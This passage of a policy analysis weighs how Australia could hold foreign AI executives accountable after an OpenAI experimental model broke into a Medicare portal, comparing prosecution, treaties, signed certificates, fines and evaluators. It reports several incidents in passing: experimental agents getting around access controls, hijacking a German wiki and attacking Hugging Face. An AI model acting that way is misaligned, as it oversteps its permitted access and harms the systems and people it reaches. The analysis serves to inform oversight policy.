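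Investment is another source of pressure. Economists expect Australia's data-centre construction to be worth A$150 billion by 2030. When the Medicare intrusion became public, OpenAI was a partner in a planned 612-megawatt facility in Sydney and Anthropic in a planned 2.16-gigawatt facility in Queensland, and both projects still needed government approval. Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* suggests that threatening AI executives with prison could discourage companies from building in Australia. That is plausible, but the article offers no evidence for it, and refusing to build there would not free an executive from liability for an extraterritorial offence.

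A data centre gives the host country something to seize, search or switch off. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the Australian government wants developers to train models in the country partly because it believes this would give the authorities more "access and influence". If a developer ran its tests in Sydney, police could get a warrant for the server logs without asking the United States for help, and some of the engineers might live nearby. The developer has most of its bargaining power before it builds, while the government is still hoping for the investment. Once the data centre is running, the government has the stronger position because the developer cannot move it.

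The threat of retaliation mainly affects whether prosecutors bring a charge, and for an executive abroad, most of the deterrent comes from the charge. In the illustration, the expected sanction abroad was 0.78 months, including the burdens of being a fugitive. If fear of tariffs or lost investment cut the chance of a charge from one in five to one in twenty, the expected sanction would fall to about 0.2 months, or six days, without any change in the law.

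## What could a country do about decisions made elsewhere?

Australia has little chance of arresting a manager in San Francisco, but it can influence what happens there in other ways. It could press the United States to prosecute, or agree on common offences by treaty. It could require a senior executive to certify a developer's safety practices before the company may sell in Australia, penalise the company's Australian business, or send in evaluators. The table compares these measures by whether they reach the decision-maker, need custody of that person, and depend on another government.

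| Measure | Reaches the person who decides? | Needs custody? | Depends on another government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution by the home state | Yes | Yes, but the home state can usually get it | Entirely |
| Offences agreed by treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes, for both the law and its enforcement |
| Signed certificate | Yes, if the right person signs | Only to imprison someone who lies | Only for an arrest abroad |
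| Fines, suspension and licences | Only through the company | No | No, though the home state may retaliate |
| Evaluation abroad | Evaluators see decisions but punish nobody | No | Usually |

### Prosecution where the decision was made

American police don't need to ask another government before arresting an executive who lives in the United States, and one American prosecution could cover harm in many countries. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The countries where those organisations are based could hardly all put the same managers on trial.

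The United States has no general offence of running a dangerous AI test. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen complained in its *Congressional Open Letter 7.29.26* (2026) that companies could run tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack "without legally enforceable standards" for safety, containment or independent oversight.

The Sanders–Casar bill would fill part of this gap. If its pause on advanced AI had been in force in June, OpenAI might have committed a crime just by training the experimental model, regardless of what the model did to the Medicare portal. A more modest bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model's development after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reported. Looking up spending on skin medicines would not meet that test.

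Even if a suitable offence existed, American prosecutors might not want to use it to protect foreigners. The closest precedent is the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, under which the United States punishes its own companies and executives for bribing foreign officials. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new investigations under the Act, arguing that enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. The department resumed them in June under narrower guidelines. American AI developers could similarly argue that prosecutions would put them at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors.

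Someone also has to investigate before anyone can prosecute. Arnold and Llerena, whose article Common Dreams quoted, wrote that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face breach had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, like the one that investigates plane crashes. It could share its findings with other countries, so Australian police would not have to make a slow request for legal assistance.

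Suppose Congress had already made it a crime to let an experimental model use the internet without live monitoring, or to wait more than 72 hours before reporting an intrusion. In June, the manager who approved the Medicare test would have faced prosecution at home. In the earlier illustration, the expected prison time from a prosecution at home was 18 times that from a prosecution abroad. In August, OpenAI would have had three days to report its security team's findings to an American agency. Services Australia would have learned of the flaw in its portal only when that agency told it. If the agency had done so promptly, Australia would have known in August, and the September email would have been unnecessary.

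### Offences agreed by treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can oblige countries to prosecute their own people. Under Article VII, each country must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and back this with criminal law. That law must also cover the country's own nationals anywhere in the world, and the country must give other members legal assistance.

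A similar treaty on AI would remove the dual-criminality problem, because every member would have a matching offence. It would also address the sovereignty objection better than any other measure, since the United States would have agreed to the rule.

Countries have been slow to carry out Article VII of the convention, which took effect in 1997. OPCW (2025), published by the organisation that oversees the convention, lists 166 of the 193 members as having reported passing legislation. Of these, 130 had laws covering all the "initial measures" the organisation looks for, and 36 had laws covering only some. The other 27 members had either passed nothing or not reported it. The number of members covering all the measures was 118 in OPCW (2021) and 128 in OPCW (2024). At about three more countries a year, the remaining 63 would need another two decades.

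Wide membership matters less for a treaty on AI, because only a few countries have companies that build the most advanced models. A treaty that the United States, China and Britain obeyed would do more than one with 190 members that left out the United States. Developers might still move their riskiest work to a country that doesn't hold executives criminally liable. Requiring members to apply their law to their nationals abroad would help, since an American executive would remain liable under American law after moving to Dubai.

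A country can also pass the law and ignore it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, yet international investigators later held its air force responsible for further chemical attacks. Article VII of the convention does not require a country that refuses to extradite a suspect to prosecute that person. Under the OECD's stricter Anti-Bribery Convention, a country that refuses to extradite someone solely because that person is its citizen must refer the case to its own prosecutors, who must not be influenced by national economic interest or relations with other states. The United States belongs to that convention but still paused its bribery investigations in 2025.

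No AI treaty open for signature appears to contain a duty like the one in Article VII. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but not to create any crimes. Sanders and Casar want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but that is only a goal for negotiators, and other countries would still have to agree on what to make criminal.

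Governments negotiating a treaty would probably start with the worst dangers, as they did with chemical weapons. A treaty that criminalised only attempts to build superintelligence, or tests that endangered many lives, would have changed nothing in the Medicare case in June, August or September. To apply there, it would have had to cover unmonitored tests and late reports, which governments are much less likely to agree on.

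### A signed statement as a condition of sale

A country can set conditions for selling to its residents without needing another government's agreement. For example, it could require an AI developer to provide a statement about its safety practices signed by a named senior executive, and make it a crime for that executive to lie in the statement.

American securities law offers a model. After accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 906 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that each periodic financial report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum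 rises to 20 years and $5 million. Foreign companies listed in the United States must also comply, so executives in London and Tokyo sign these certificates.

To convict someone of approving an unsafe test, prosecutors have to establish what precautions were reasonable, who made the decision and what that person foresaw. For a false statement, they have to prove that the executive signed it, which settles who is responsible, and that the executive knew it was untrue. If the statement concerns a plain fact, such as whether every test had live monitoring, prosecutors can use the company's logs to establish whether it was true, without anyone having to decide how safe an AI test should be.

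Distance would also be a smaller legal problem. Under section 16.2 of the Criminal Code, an executive in San Francisco who sent a false certificate to Canberra would have acted partly in Australia, so the foreign-law defence would not apply. American law also punishes lying to the government, which would make the dual-criminality test easier to meet. But Australia would need a penalty long enough for extradition from the United States, and the 12-month maximum for its existing offence of giving false information to a federal body is probably too short.

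Knowledge would still be hard to prove. Prosecutions under section 906 have been rare, and the best-known one failed. Richard Scrushy was chief executive of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Two of its former finance chiefs, Weston Smith and William Owens, testified against him after pleading guilty to charges that included false certification. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

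A legislature could make that defence harder by requiring executives to certify what they had personally done. An executive might have to state, "I have read the security team's record of incidents, and we have reported every intrusion in it." Anyone who signed without reading the record would be lying, even if they knew of no intrusion. The law should not require anyone to certify that a model is safe. Nobody can be sure of that for the most advanced models, so only reckless executives would sign.

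Suppose Australia had required OpenAI's chief executive to sign such a certificate every month, stating that every experimental model with internet access had live monitoring. At the end of May, he would have had to ask whether that was true. If it was not, OpenAI could have installed the monitoring, taken its experimental models off the internet or stopped selling in Australia. Monitoring might have caught the June intrusion within hours, and a model without an internet connection could not have reached the portal.

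By 31 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion, but the company had not told Australia. If a certificate had been due that day, the chief executive would have had to report the intrusion or sign a statement that OpenAI's own records contradicted. Services Australia would have heard ten days earlier than it did. A quarterly certificate, on the same schedule as many financial reports, would not have been due until 30 September. OpenAI had sent its email by then, so the certificate would not have shortened the delay.

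A certificate therefore needs a separate reporting deadline. A 72-hour limit would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. That limit seems achievable, since the company told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC. But 72 hours may still be too long to protect a server. Tony Burke said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a known flaw and now take about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

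The same article reports that Richard Marles met Sam Altman in September, a week before OpenAI formally told the government about the intrusion. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the intrusion when they met. If he had certified on 31 August that he had read the incident record, he would have known about it before the meeting.

A certificate would be most useful when staff know about an incident and senior people want to keep it quiet. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose its agents' hijacking of a German wiki site, which a swarm of them had carried out earlier in the year. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them not to talk about it. OpenAI confirmed the incident but denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees are right, an executive required to sign a certificate during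 those weeks would have had to disclose the incident or tell a lie that several colleagues could expose.

A developer with no business in Australia has no reason to sign the certificate, which is the weakness of the whole approach. The certificate has to cover the company's internal tests as well as the products it sells, because the model that broke into the Medicare portal was never for sale.

### Fines, suspensions and licences

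Australia can impose a financial penalty on a developer without having anyone in custody, but it may struggle to collect it. American courts do not enforce foreign criminal fines and generally refuse to enforce other foreign penalties. Australia would have to take the money from the company's Australian assets, or rely on the company's wish to keep trading in Australia.

European regulators have had trouble enforcing fines against Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the Dutch fine unenforceable and appears to have paid none of the four fines. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could fine the company's managers personally.

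A developer with many paying customers in a country has more to lose by leaving, but there is still a limit to the fine a small country can collect. Suppose a developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion expects to make $1 billion in profit from Australia over the next ten years. A fine of 5 per cent of that revenue would be $2.5 billion. The developer would lose less by leaving than by paying, unless it had valuable assets in Australia or feared that other countries would follow Australia's example.

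Large fines can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. At the October hearing Kwon agreed that the Medicare intrusion "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. If a company thinks outsiders have a one in twenty chance of finding an intrusion, reporting it is less expensive on average only when the fine for hiding it is more than 20 times the fine for a reported intrusion.

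In the Medicare case, the prospect of a large fine might have persuaded OpenAI to pay for better monitoring before June. In August, the same prospect would have given the company a reason not to report the security team's finding, unless prompt reporting reduced the fine. In September, the government could have imposed the fine, but a court might not have allowed a fine of billions of dollars for an intrusion that did so little damage.

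Suspending ChatGPT would have been even harder to justify, because it would have punished Australians who use it for work without stopping the experimental agents. Suspension makes more sense as a response to continued defiance, such as a refusal to answer the regulator or give evaluators access. A government could also take the smaller step of not buying the developer's products.

Licences for data centres give a country some influence before anything goes wrong. The Australian committee's Recommendation 25 proposes licences for facilities such as large data centres, but these would enforce standards on power, water and location. The committee did not decide who would need a licence or who would issue it, according to Piper Alderman. Parliament could add a condition that any developer using the centre must monitor its tests and report intrusions. If the condition covered only work done there,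 it would not have applied to the Medicare test, which OpenAI presumably ran in the United States. If it covered the developer's tests everywhere, the data centre's owner could lose its licence over a tenant's conduct in California.

### Evaluators inside the company

The committee also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. In its October letter to the prime minister, it proposed requiring these evaluators to report to the government any risks and incidents they find, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. For companies that train their models offshore, it suggested using the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Lundie noted in *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) that Australia had planned from the outset for its own institute to join the network.

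An evaluator could have made the most difference in August. With access to the security team's records, they would have seen the Medicare intrusion by the 12th and had a duty to report it, so Services Australia would not have had to find the news in a public inbox in September. It is less certain that an evaluator would have helped in June, because OpenAI's later review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age, and no evaluator could have watched them all. But one could have asked whether an alarm would sound if an experimental model got around a website's access controls.

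Evaluators would make the signed certificate more credible, though they do not punish executives. If an evaluator had warned the chief executive in writing that tests were running without monitoring, he could hardly claim later that he had signed in good faith.

Australia could make access to a company's San Francisco office a condition of selling in Australia, and leave the company to decide whether to accept. It could not send officials in without permission, because using official powers on American soil that way would violate American sovereignty. The United States already sets a similar condition for medicines. Its inspectors visit drug factories in India and China, and since 2012 American law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory refuses them entry. The American government would therefore find it awkward to object to the principle, though it might still object to foreign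 officials seeing a leading developer's secrets.

Using the network would ease that concern, since American evaluators could inspect American companies, though Australia would then depend on those evaluators to report bad news about an important American industry. The institutes also have limited powers. The British institute tests models in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, as the minister Kanishka Narayan told parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Australia's institute was to be purely advisory, with A$30 million in funding and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. But the government now wants it to carry out the independent assessments that the new law would require.

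That budget of A$30 million is small for the job. In October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day on reviewing its old records for incidents, a rate that would use up the whole budget in about six weeks. Britain's institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). Staffing is also a problem, because the people who understand these systems mostly work for the companies. Information Age reported that Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked of the government's plan for independent testing, "Where are those people in the plan?"

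A country could cover the cost of evaluations by charging developers a fee, as many do with banks and drug companies. The fee would have to go to the regulator, and the regulator would choose the evaluators, so that developers could not pick lenient ones.

### When the other side is stronger

A threat to deny market access is weaker when the country making it needs the product. In June 2026, the same month as the Medicare intrusion, the United States restricted the most advanced AI models to American nationals. Australian researchers and companies briefly lost access to them, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary inquiry. If Australia shut out American developers, it would lose access to models that the United States has already shown it can withhold. The academy wants Australia to invest in its own computing power and AI models, which would make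 the country less vulnerable, but it expects this to take ten years and A$2 billion.

Smaller and poorer countries have even less influence. A Pacific island state could pass the same certification law as Australia, and a developer could ignore it with almost no consequences. The island's hospitals and government websites would be just as exposed to a runaway agent as Australia's.

Countries could improve their position by acting together. If Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all required the same signed certificate and shared the evaluators' reports, a developer would have to sign only once, and the five governments could split the cost of checking what it signed. A developer that refused would lose all five markets. If each country also made lying on the certificate a crime, an executive who lied would risk arrest in any of the five, and could avoid them all only by giving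 up a great deal of business travel. Smaller countries could adopt the certificate too, without bargaining with the developer themselves.

Other governments could copy the certificate to censor chatbots, as Thailand could use its law on insulting the king. Democracies cannot prevent that, but they can limit their own certificate to facts about tests and incidents and exclude anything about what a model may say.
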